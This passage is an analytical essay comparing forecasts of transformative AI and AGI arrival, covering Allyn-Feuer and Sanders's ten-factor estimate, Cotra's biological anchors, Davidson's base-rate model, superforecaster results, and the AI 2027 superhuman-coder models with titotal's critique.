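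Sanders replied that the list is in logical order. The first five figures give the chance that the world would reach transformative AGI if nothing derailed it, and the last five give the chance that nothing does. On this reading, multiplying the figures makes sense, and a pandemic in 2030 could count as a derailment even though the robots were due in 2042.

The critic answered that the essay sometimes relies on the other reading. It assigns a higher risk to war because rival countries would fear a nation with AGI, and to engineered pandemics because AI would help people make them. Those dangers depend on advanced AI already existing. Sanders said that expensive or uneven AGI would come well before the cheap, widely used kind, leaving time for rivals to react. That is plausible, but the figures then depend on the length of that interval, which the essay never estimates.

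The same reading also creates an imbalance. The essay has five events for extreme developments that slow AI down and none for extreme developments that speed it up. The critic suggested three: an international race for AGI, scientific breakthroughs made by an expensive early AGI, and a surge of investment. If each has a 5% chance of putting the world back on course, the chance that at least one does is about 14%, and the total becomes

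0.99 × 14% + 0.01 × 38% ≈ 14%

At 1% each, these possibilities add up to about 3%. Sanders agreed that he and Allyn-Feuer had not given them explicit probabilities, and said that assigning them would be very reasonable.

The 14% is probably too high. On the essay's figures, the world is usually far from the target, so an investment boom would have to overcome several large obstacles at once, whereas a war only has to cause a delay of a few years to make the world miss it. But because the original total is so small, even a small chance of a boom succeeding can account for most of the revised total.

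### Learning in parallel

The 40% estimate for fast learning rests on an analogy with people, who take twenty to thirty years to learn a skilled job. Much of that learning has to happen in sequence, since each attempt depends on the result of the last. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the example of an AI chef, which can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a human can. If AGI with human-like learning appeared in 2038, it would have only a few years to learn nearly every job.

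The critics answered that 10,000 copies of a program can practise at the same time and share what they learn. Even a tenfold speedup would cut twenty years of training to two. People also learn to use an unfamiliar machine in tens of hours, because they already know so much else. And AI systems had become better than any human at Go within days by playing against themselves.

Sanders accepted most of this but thought that the need for real-world feedback would still slow progress on many jobs. A program can simulate a game of Go perfectly, but companies had spent billions of dollars on test cars and human supervisors without producing a reliable driver. He had difficulty imagining how an AI could use millions of parallel attempts to learn to teach children to swim. He was also open to a higher figure, and said that Allyn-Feuer was more pessimistic about this event than he was.

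His use of self-driving cars drew a good objection. The essay says existing algorithms aren't good enough and existing computers are far too weak. Either problem alone could explain why cars learned slowly, so the cars provide little separate evidence that learning from real-world experience is a third obstacle.

### Other routes

The critics' broadest complaint was that progress on one event can make up for a shortfall in another. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips that AGI needs, and a more intelligent AI might manage with clumsier robots. Requiring success on every item leaves this out. For example, if five independent quantities each have an even chance of being above average, all five will be above average 3% of the time, but their total will be above average about half the time.

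Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for some of this. In their cost estimate, efficient software can make up for weak chips, and their production estimate covers a wide range of needs. Their list has no such trade-off between algorithms and fast learning, or between intelligence and robots.

They also thought it unlikely that AI would automate research and then remove the remaining obstacles itself before 2043. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that fed steam engines, and computers helped engineers design better computers, yet growth stayed gradual in both cases. They added that research depends on money and equipment as well as intelligence. Millions of clever people don't work on AI, and companies could hire more of them now. One critic replied that an AI researcher, unlike a new employee, could work all day and night and be copied instantly.

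Sanders thought the two sides disagreed most about how fast this self-improvement would be. If AI speeds up research only modestly, the ten events remain separate obstacles, and multiplying their probabilities is reasonable. If the effect is large, the events tend to happen together, and the product is much too low. The list doesn't help settle the disagreement, because each side has to judge the size of the effect before it can fill in the probabilities.

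### What has happened since 2023

Running costs were the main reason for the low total, and current prices suggest that 16% was too pessimistic. According to Zvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, for $0.52 per task, which a person on $25 an hour earns in 75 seconds.

The same price can be used to check the essay's estimate of the brain's computing power. At $2.50 an hour, $0.52 rents an H100 for about twelve and a half minutes, enough for roughly 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. A brain performs that many in less than a hundredth of a second by the essay's lower estimate, so someone who spent a minute on the puzzle would use about 8,000 times as many. The calculation assumes that the price covers the cost of computing, and the true ratio may be several times smaller because newer chips do more per dollar. Still,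 AI seems to need hundreds or thousands of times less computing power on this task than the essay estimates for a brain. Short puzzles can't show what it would cost to run a machine that did a whole job, so the cost for nearly all human work remains unknown.

Investment in chips has grown much faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. When they wrote, Nvidia's data-centre business was earning about $4 billion a quarter and growing 50% a year. They called this growth "blistering" and thought it would be aggressive to assume it would last until 2042. At that rate, quarterly data-centre revenue would have been about $16.5 billion by mid-2026. Fortune (August 2026), in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, reported quarterly data-centre revenue of $89 billion.

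Revenue isn't the same as output, because prices change. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that Nvidia used about 20,000 wafers a year in 2023. Even if it now earns twice as much from each wafer, its output has grown to about 220,000 a year, slightly more than the 200,000 a year they thought necessary if AGI needed a million wafers in total. The next level, ten million wafers, would require about nine times Nvidia's current output.

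They also doubted that investors would pay for such an expansion, and described $1 trillion for power plants as far beyond any private investment ever made. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of nearly three-quarters of that for 2026 alone (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*). Most of the money won't go into power plants, and electricity may now be harder to expand than chip production. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking lists the largest operating AI data centre at about 0.95 gigawatts, while the ten-million-wafer level would need about 100 gigawatts in total. Even so, 46% looks too low, given this spending and the mistake in conditioning.

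The evidence on training methods is more mixed. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reported that the company's model Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic was describing its own product, and writing code is only part of an engineer's job. But AI clearly didn't need twenty years of practice to become useful at it, which makes 40% look low for work on a computer. This is weaker evidence about teaching swimming, because a program can test its code in seconds and practise again almost for free.

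The 60% estimate for robots remains unsettled. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that a robot lasting 20,000 hours could cost up to $200,000, and in 2023 Boston Dynamics was already selling its four-legged Spot for $75,000. They also thought the world would need about 40 million robots a year, and making that many is the greater difficulty. Tesla took thirteen years to go from its first car to a million cars a year. Sanders also suggested checking whether companies hire people to operate robots remotely. Many people would do this for very low pay, so if robot bodies could do most physical jobs, companies would already be hiring operators. Widespread hiring of this kind would suggest that 60% was too low.

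In a rough revision, raising the probability for algorithms to 90%, running costs to 50%, and chips and power to 80%, while keeping the other seven figures, gives a combined probability of 3.3%. Also raising fast learning and robots to 80% each gives 8.7%. These numbers are only illustrations, but the total gets near the judges' range only with more optimism about physical work, where there is the least new evidence.

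The forecast won't resolve until January 2043, and the result may not show who was right. If transformative AGI hasn't arrived by then, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who gave that outcome a probability of 99.6%, will have done only slightly better than the most sceptical judge, who gave it 90%. If it has arrived, the judge will have given it 25 times the probability that they did.

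## Required computing power set against a direct estimate

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions and got a result far below the direct judgments of their day. In her 2020 report on "biological anchors" for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra also decomposed the question, but she built her forecast around a single condition, enough computing power to train the AI. Her date was earlier than those in the researcher surveys. In a 2021 report for the same funder, Tom Davidson didn't model the steps towards general AI, and his probabilities were much lower than Cotra's.

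### How much computing power training might take

Cotra asked when an AI project would first be able to afford to train a "transformative model". She meant a single model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies of it were running. Researchers measure the work of training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

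In a visual guide to the report, Epoch AI gives some reasons for focusing on computing power. Several methods behind modern AI had existed for decades but became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to run them at scale. Computing power is also easy to measure, unlike ideas, which have no unit.

Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. The answer depends on what counts as training, so she used six estimates, called anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

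| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A model as powerful as a brain, with feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A model as powerful as a brain, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
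| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, but feedback takes 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, but feedback takes 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as animals have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

The horizon is the amount of experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Feedback is immediate for a model that guesses the next word in a sentence, but it might take months for one learning to run a company. A longer horizon means more computation for each round of feedback. Cotra had no good way to measure the right horizon, and she called it her largest source of uncertainty.

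For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed about as fast as a nematode, a tiny worm. For the lifetime anchor, she raised the raw figure because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because a very low requirement would have implied that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had a substantial chance of being transformative.

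Cotra gives 30% of the weight to anchors below the medium-horizon one and 40% to those above it, so the median of her distribution lies near 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about 300 billion times as much computation as training GPT-3 took.

### When a project could afford it

Each anchor is an estimate of the computation needed with 2020 methods. Cotra then projected three trends that would make it possible to meet that requirement. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors. She expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of about a million. She also projected that spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a ceiling based on past megaprojects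 such as the Manhattan Project.

Taking two and a half years for the algorithms, the three trends after 2025 multiply to

2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2) ≈ 1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5 times a year

This product is the growth in effective compute, and at 2.5 times a year it rises tenfold every 2.6 years. Going from GPT-3 to 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP requires growth of 11.5 factors of ten, which takes 29 years and gives a date of 2049. Cotra's full calculation included the early rush of spending, the limits and the whole range of requirements. It gave an 8% chance that the computing power would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with the probability passing 50% in 2052. She chose the round number 2050 as her median to avoid suggesting too much precision. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, which announced the work, she described the quantitative estimates as "very much in flux".

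She thought the model probably overstated the chance of transformative AI within the next few years, because good data, testing or regulatory approval might be missing even if the computing power was affordable. She expected it to probably understate the chance for dates many decades away, because by then someone would have found another way to build it. She used the result as a rough forecast for dates 10 to 50 years ahead, where she couldn't tell which error would be larger.

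Cotra's date was about a decade earlier than those from surveys of her time. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar lists three surveys from 2017 to 2019 that put roughly human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2060, 2061 and 2068. Part of the gap arises because Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, which she considered a weaker condition than HLMI, since machines could transform an economy by working alongside people without outdoing them at every task.

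By 2022, Cotra had moved her median for transformative AI to 2040, twenty years earlier than the HLMI date in that year's AI Impacts survey. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, which accounts for some of the change without any new evidence about AI. She also thought it more likely that training with short horizons would be enough, and AI had progressed faster than she expected. Possible regulation and the enormous investment required were reasons to expect transformative AI later.

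The new curve rises by 15 percentage points between 2036 and 2040, but by only 10 between 2040 and 2050. Someone with these beliefs who reached 2040 without transformative AI would give it a 20% chance of arriving by 2050. That makes sense if today's methods will either succeed fairly soon or turn out to need something nobody has found.

### An estimate from base rates

Davidson imagined a person who had gone into isolation in 1956 and since then had heard only how many researchers and computers the field had, and that AGI hadn't arrived. His formula for the chance of success on the next trial, after N failures, is

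1 / (N + m)

where 1/m is the chance that a well-informed person would have given to the very first trial. Laplace's rule, which Davidson rejected, sets m at 2. His preferred value was about 300.

In his report for Open Philanthropy, he based this value on several comparisons. Serious scientific fields sometimes reach very ambitious goals within decades, as physicists did with the atomic bomb, so he wanted at least a 5% chance of AGI in the first fifty years, which keeps the first-trial chance above 1 in 1,000. But he counted only two technological developments in the past 10,000 years that had transformed work and society, the Neolithic and industrial revolutions. Even after allowing for faster modern progress, he kept the chance below about 1 in 100. He gave less weight to comparisons with other exciting technologies and with famous mathematical conjectures.

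If each year is one trial, N was 64 at the end of 2020, and the chance of failing every year to the end of 2036 is

(363/364) × (364/365) × … × (378/379) = 363/379 ≈ 96%

This leaves about a 4% chance of success by 2036. Davidson then adjusted for the growth of the field. He counted a 4% rise in the number of researchers as one trial, so the 11% annual growth he found meant 2.75 trials a year, and the estimate for 2036 rose to 8%. Counting trials by growth in computing power raised it to 15%. His overall central estimates, given earlier, were 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, and they include some weight on AGI being impossible. His plausible range for 2100 was 5% to 35%.

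The two forecasts are close for 2036. A summary that Hadshar quotes gives more than 10% for Cotra's model, against Davidson's 8%. By 2060, Cotra's figure has passed 50% while Davidson's is 13%, and by 2100 they are 78% and 20%. Davidson's definition of AGI is stricter, but the difference in how the two forecasts are calculated matters more. Cotra's model sets a fixed computing requirement that growth brings closer every year, while Davidson's treats each year without AGI as a failed trial, which slightly lowers the chance of success in each later one.

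Davidson's estimate also rises much less when computing power grows quickly, because it still depends mostly on the comparison with past technologies. If the computation used for the largest models quadruples every year for a decade, that amounts to about 76 trials, since he counted each 20% increase as one trial. At least 64 trials have already failed, so the chance of success in that decade is at most 1 − 363/439, or 17%.

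Davidson's 20% was only a starting point, and a reader could move a long way from it towards Cotra's 78% after studying her evidence, so the gap between the two isn't a disagreement between complete forecasts. The methods also partly overlap. In one version of his calculation, Davidson set the first-trial chance by assuming that AGI would be 50% likely once a single system had used as much computation as a human brain does in thirty years, or as evolution did.

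### The same forecasters by both methods

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament comes closest to testing both methods on the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it over four months in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions). Some questions covered inputs to Cotra's model, so the institute could use the superforecasters' answers to calculate a date from the model. It kept Cotra's distribution for how much computing power would be required and changed only how much would be available.

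After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, the forecasters answered direct questions about AGI and transformative AI in a questionnaire. The table gives the superforecasters' figures.

| What they forecast | Number answering | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for transformative AI is affordable (calculated from their inputs) | 29–32 | 20% | 35% | about 60% |
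| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists (tournament) | 26–32 | 21% | | 75% |
| AGI (questionnaire) | 78 | | 13% | |
| Transformative AI (questionnaire) | 78 | | 3.8% | |

If the calculated curve rises steadily between 2070 and 2100, it passes 50% in the late 2080s, more than thirty years later than Cotra's own result. Both calculations use her computing requirement, so the whole difference comes from the superforecasters' slower trends.

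For 2070, the 35% reached by decomposition is still far above the direct answers, but the questions were about different things. The 35% is only the chance that somebody could pay for enough computing power. The questionnaire defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that causes an equally profound transformation. It defined transformative AI as AI in a world where one year's output exceeds the previous record by 15%.

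All three figures could be consistent. If AGI requires that computing power, then

P(AGI by 2070) = P(affordable by 2070) × P(AGI by 2070 | affordable by 2070)

and the 13% follows if the superforecasters put the last term at 37%. For transformative AI the term would be 11%. Some of them did doubt that computing power would be enough. Hadshar quotes one team's summary, which reported disagreement about whether adding hardware and refining existing methods could produce AGI without a lot of other research.

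The samples also differ. Only about 30 superforecasters answered the questions behind the calculation, while 78 answered the questionnaire. Those who answered the questionnaire had no reward for accuracy and no discussion with teammates. The questionnaire also overlapped with the release of ChatGPT, which would probably have raised the direct answers.

On the same questionnaire, forecasters estimated the probability of transformative AI by 2070 and the probability that world output would exceed its previous record by 15% in some year by 2100. The second event is the one that defined transformative AI, and it had thirty more years to happen, so its probability should have been at least as high. But the superforecasters gave it 3%, compared with 3.8% for transformative AI, and the experts gave it 10%, compared with 16%. Mentioning AI seems to have raised the answers, even among experienced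 forecasters, so the difference between 35% and 13% can't be attributed entirely to the method.

In the tournament, the superforecasters also estimated directly when a single AI system would pass a set of four tests. Their median was 2060, a much earlier date. Their direct estimates were therefore earlier or later than the date their inputs implied, depending on the target.

### How the inputs have fared

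Cotra's largest error was about algorithmic progress. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, which measured how much computation newer image-recognition programs needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012. By 2019, the newer programs needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving, every two to three years, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test and nobody could yet do that for transformative AI. She admitted she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

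Algorithmic progress has been about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, while Cotra assumed 1.3-fold. Astral Codex Ten attributes the gap to the choice of test. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is slower on easy ones like matching AlexNet, where people had already found most of the savings.

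With the corrected rate of threefold gains a year from algorithms, Cotra's trends together multiply effective computing power by 5.6 a year instead of 2.5, and the simple calculation from GPT-3 ends in 2035 instead of 2049. Keeping Hernandez and Brown's 16-month figure would have given 2043, so six of those fourteen years come from Cotra's decision to slow that trend.

Physical computing power has grown quickly too. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Grok-3 used about a thousand times as much computation as GPT-3, which works out to roughly a fourfold increase every year. Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, attributes the growth to spending that rises about 2.5-fold each year and hardware that becomes 35% to 60% more cost-effective each year. Cotra's figure for hardware was close, at 32%. She also expected the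 rapid rise in spending up to 2025, but not the trend towards longer training runs.

Her assumption that spending would then slow to 41% growth a year now looks doubtful. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to raise their capital spending by 77% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, although much of that money pays for running AI and for other services rather than training.

Astral Codex Ten combines a 3.6-fold annual increase in physical computing power with a threefold gain from algorithms, which gives 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute. It says Cotra had expected 3.6-fold growth in total, but her halving and doubling times give 2.5-fold, which is also the figure Crox reports for the later model that Davidson built on hers. The table shows when a project starting from GPT-3 in 2020 would reach each anchor at the two rates. The table leaves out Cotra's rapid early growth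 in spending, which would make the dates in the first column earlier, and her limits on prices and spending, which would make the latest ones later.

| Anchor | At Cotra's 2.5-fold growth | At 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2043 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2046 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2056 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2066 | 2037 |

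The lifetime anchor's requirement has probably been met since 2025, while the other anchors remain untested. After five years of threefold annual efficiency gains, Grok-3's 10²⁶ FLOP is equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 2020 efficiency, twice the lifetime figure. No change on the scale of the industrial revolution has followed so far, so either the lifetime anchor was too low, as Cotra suspected when she gave it a 5% weight, or computing power alone isn't enough.

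Crox updated Davidson's 2023 model, which extends Cotra's approach by letting AI speed up its own development. The model's original date for automating the whole economy was about 2040. Using Epoch AI's measured trends moved it to late 2034. Crox then added an estimate that 2024 AI systems could do 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP and moved the average date to about 2030. Crox concedes that the 2.5% figure is hard to support with evidence.

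Forecasters who guess one input badly can still give a sensible answer if they allow for enough uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, pointed out in 2022 that Cotra had used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices where she needed ranges. Her model gave less than a 10% chance of arrival by the dates many forecasters now give as their medians. The superforecasters predicted even slower trends and did worse than she did on the supply side.

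A less charitable explanation is that Cotra chose her forecast first and fitted the inputs to it. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 critique, argued that any institution can get a long report full of equations to reach a conclusion that won't shock it. On this view, if a correct figure for algorithms had produced 2035, Cotra would have adjusted some other input. Her median was close to the survey results, and in 2020 a date of 2035 might well have made her recheck her numbers. But this explanation is a guess about her motives, and it fits poorly with her decision to publish her reasons for slowing the trend and give readers a tool for trying their own assumptions.

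### "The trick that never works"

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach and called timelines inspired by biology "the trick that never works". He thought the brain's computation was not a useful guide to how much a machine would need, because the machine would work differently and its requirement would depend on what its designers knew. He also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. If existing methods would produce AGI only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then, so he expected AGI sooner than Cotra did.

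Cotra had anticipated part of this objection. She thought her median could be useful even if transformative AI came from a different method, because ignoring other paths would make her estimate too late, ignoring unforeseen obstacles would make it too early, and the two errors might roughly cancel out.

His conclusion has held up better than his reason for it. Most forecasters now expect AGI well before 2050, but Astral Codex Ten attributes this to existing methods improving faster than Cotra assumed, not to new methods replacing them. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this and points to test-time compute, the extra computation that recent models use to work through a problem before answering. It cites estimates that GPT-5 took only two or three times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas training computation had grown about a hundredfold between earlier generations.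 If that is right, some recent progress came from a source that Cotra's model left out.

One commenter there defended her, arguing that test-time compute can't replace larger training runs for long. It delivered about two years of progress almost for free, the commenter said, but using more of it soon costs more than hiring people. That may be true, but two years is a large share of the roughly eleven years in the corrected calculation.

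Astral Codex Ten also credits the model because, with corrected inputs, it predicts AGI in about 2030, which matches what many people now expect. This is weak support, because nobody yet knows whether 2030 is right, and people who expect AGI then may have been influenced by Cotra's model or its successors.

### Averaging the anchors

The anchors run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, and critics doubted that a weighted average of such different guesses would be meaningful. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* takes the evolution anchor as the clearest case. Nematodes account for over 90% of its computation, although how much individual worms compute has no obvious bearing on how humans evolved. The critique argues that a method that includes such a number gives no reason to trust its other numbers, and that averaging can't fix estimates unrelated to what they are supposed to measure.

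In a review of the report, the economist David Roodman also questioned the weighting. A commenter on *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* replied that Cotra had offered the anchors as competing hypotheses, not as several measurements of one quantity. A forecaster who thinks one of several incompatible theories is true, but doesn't know which, would normally give each a probability. Cotra included evolution as a rough upper limit because human engineers should be able to find intelligence more efficiently than blind search did.

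Astral Codex Ten replies that the extremes cancel, so keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the date. It also says that the choice of horizon matters little over a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. The second claim depends on the growth rate. In the table above, the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are 13 years apart at Cotra's rate and 5 years apart at the faster one. There was good reason to worry about the horizon under her 2020 assumptions, but there is less with today's figures.

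### Whether enough computing power is enough

The model's date is too early if a project with enough computing power still lacks something else, such as suitable training data or permission to proceed. But the 2020 requirement may not be necessary. Training one huge model is a brute-force approach, and a better method could need much less computing power. Epoch AI therefore calls the result a "soft upper bound" on the date.

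These two errors work in opposite directions, but they need not be equal. A forecaster who thinks affordable computing power has only a 50% chance of leading to transformative AI by 2050 should cut Cotra's 47% to about 24%, then add the probability they give to routes that need less computing power. The first adjustment could be estimated from the missing requirements whose probabilities Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied, but this would bring the same problems with conditional probability.

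In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, called the model the best available method for making a best guess, but he later argued that it was better at setting bounds on the date than at pinpointing it. He thought even a reader who rejects most of the details should notice that computing power would probably reach some of the more extreme anchors this century. At the growth rates measured since then, that could happen in the 2030s.

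The supply side of the model has attracted far less criticism than the anchors, and later forecasters have kept it. Daniel Kokotajlo praised Cotra's framework but replaced the biological comparisons with his own estimate of how much computing power AGI would need. Forecasters can now base that estimate partly on what existing AI systems do, which Cotra could hardly have done with GPT-3. They can still underestimate the pace of progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, reported that her January predictions about software engineering for all of 2026 already felt "much too conservative" by February.

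## Stages from today's coding agents to automated research

By 2025, forecasters could extrapolate from AI systems' performance instead of starting from the human brain as Cotra had. METR had timed people on a set of software tasks and recorded which ones each AI system completed. The longest time horizon, meaning the length of task a system could complete, measured by how long it took people, was doubling every few months.

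The *AI 2027* team built two models on this trend to estimate when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder". *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI that does the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing power. A superhuman coder needn't be good at anything besides coding, so it isn't AGI, but in the *AI 2027* scenario it speeds up the research that leads to AGI.

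### Extending a trend to a threshold

The simpler model starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which in early 2025 had an 80% success rate on tasks that took people 15 minutes. Each forecaster chose the time horizon a superhuman coder would need, counted the doublings required to reach it, and estimated how long those doublings would take.

Jurkovic's median requirement was 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland's was 10 years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real projects, but he raised the figure because METR's tasks give clearer feedback than real work and the people METR timed weren't top experts. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

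Both used a median doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would stay constant, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each would take 10% more. In the first two cases, the number of months needed for n doublings is

4.5 × n, if the doubling time is constant

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), if it shrinks

| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Wait, constant doubling time | Wait, shrinking doubling time |
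|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (240 working hours) | 9.9 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (20,000 working hours) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The second requirement is more than 80 times the first. Meeting it takes 29 months longer if the doubling time stays constant, but only 8 months longer if the doubling time shrinks. So a forecaster who expects shrinking doubling times can be badly wrong about the requirement and still get nearly the same date.

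The full model adds about four months for making the coder fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better systems than they release. It then shortens the remaining time to account for AI's help with research. The simulations gave both forecasters a median of 2027.

### Seven gaps after a benchmark

Lifland puts more weight on the second model. It first estimates when AI will score 1.5 on RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic thought the best human would score about that in eight hours, and the best AI system at the time scored about 0.6. The model then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between those short, tidy tasks and the coding done at an AI company. Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so AI has to reach them in order.

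Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also made forecasts, and two of them estimated the gaps. The table gives median durations in months, assuming the 2024 pace of AI progress.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon: projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity: very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
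| Feedback: vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects: several codebases that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation: the company's own projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The forecasters had data on time horizons and costs, but relied much more on judgment for the other gaps. Lifland's 80% range for closing the feedback gap was 0.8 to 45 months. FutureSearch expected this to take much longer because an AI without clear tests would have to work out the changing and sometimes conflicting aims of dozens of people.

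| Median date for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 | 2027 | not estimated |
| Benchmark-and-gaps model | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgment | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

All three overall judgments give later dates than the models do. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, FutureSearch says it added about a year, mainly because governments might intervene, leading companies might stumble, and those companies might not make superhuman coders their top priority. The published forecasts therefore end with a judgment about how far to trust the models' calculations.

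### How faster research shortens the list

Each gap added to a sequence lengthens the total time, but AI's help with research shortens it, because progress speeds up as AI closes the gaps.

Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast. In the model, half of AI progress comes from algorithms and half from computing power, which AI doesn't speed up. Overall progress with a superhuman coder is therefore (8.5 + 1)/2, or 4.75, times as fast as in 2024. At that pace, a gap listed as six months takes less than six weeks.

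The speed-up grows with the share of the list completed. If it rises from 1.1 to 8.5, its average effect over the whole list shortens Lifland's 42.5 months to about 22. When the physicist titotal ran Lifland's version of the model without the speed-up, the median date was four years later.

A mistake about the speed-up can therefore matter as much as a missing gap. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic reported a bug in how their code calculated it. Halfway through the list, the code made algorithmic progress 3.06 times as fast instead of 1.87. With the intended formula, the 42.5 months shrink to about 28 instead of 22. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the bug changed the simulated median by about nine months. They also found a mistake in Lifland's reasoning about the cost and speed gap. Correcting it would have changed the estimate for that gap from 6.9 months to 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending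 on the data used.

### A curve that reaches infinity

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of these models. Its first objection is to the shrinking doubling times. In the formula above, 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) never exceeds 45, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon 45 months after March 2025, at the end of 2028, whatever the starting horizon or the requirement. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still in mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

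The date depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, yet the original model included no uncertainty in that figure. Lifland and Jurkovic argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks might be easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. That would support some acceleration, but titotal found no good reason for this particular curve.

The fit to past data was also poor. When titotal ran the speed-up formula backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. METR's data had only 11 points, so very different curves could fit them. Of two curves that fitted almost equally well, one gave a horizon of a few months in 2030 and the other gave an infinite horizon by then.

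Another problem with the second model was that its simulation used dates Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen by judgment, even though they had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores. To fit that curve, they had to assume a maximum score. When titotal fitted it without that assumption, the result put AI already near its limit. Lifland replied that such a fit made no sense, because known solutions to the tasks scored about twice as high.

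Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes. They agreed that a widely shared graph of the forecast didn't represent the model, and dropped one argument for the accelerating curve. They still defended including factors with little data, arguing that leaving them out would also distort the date. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the critique but argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

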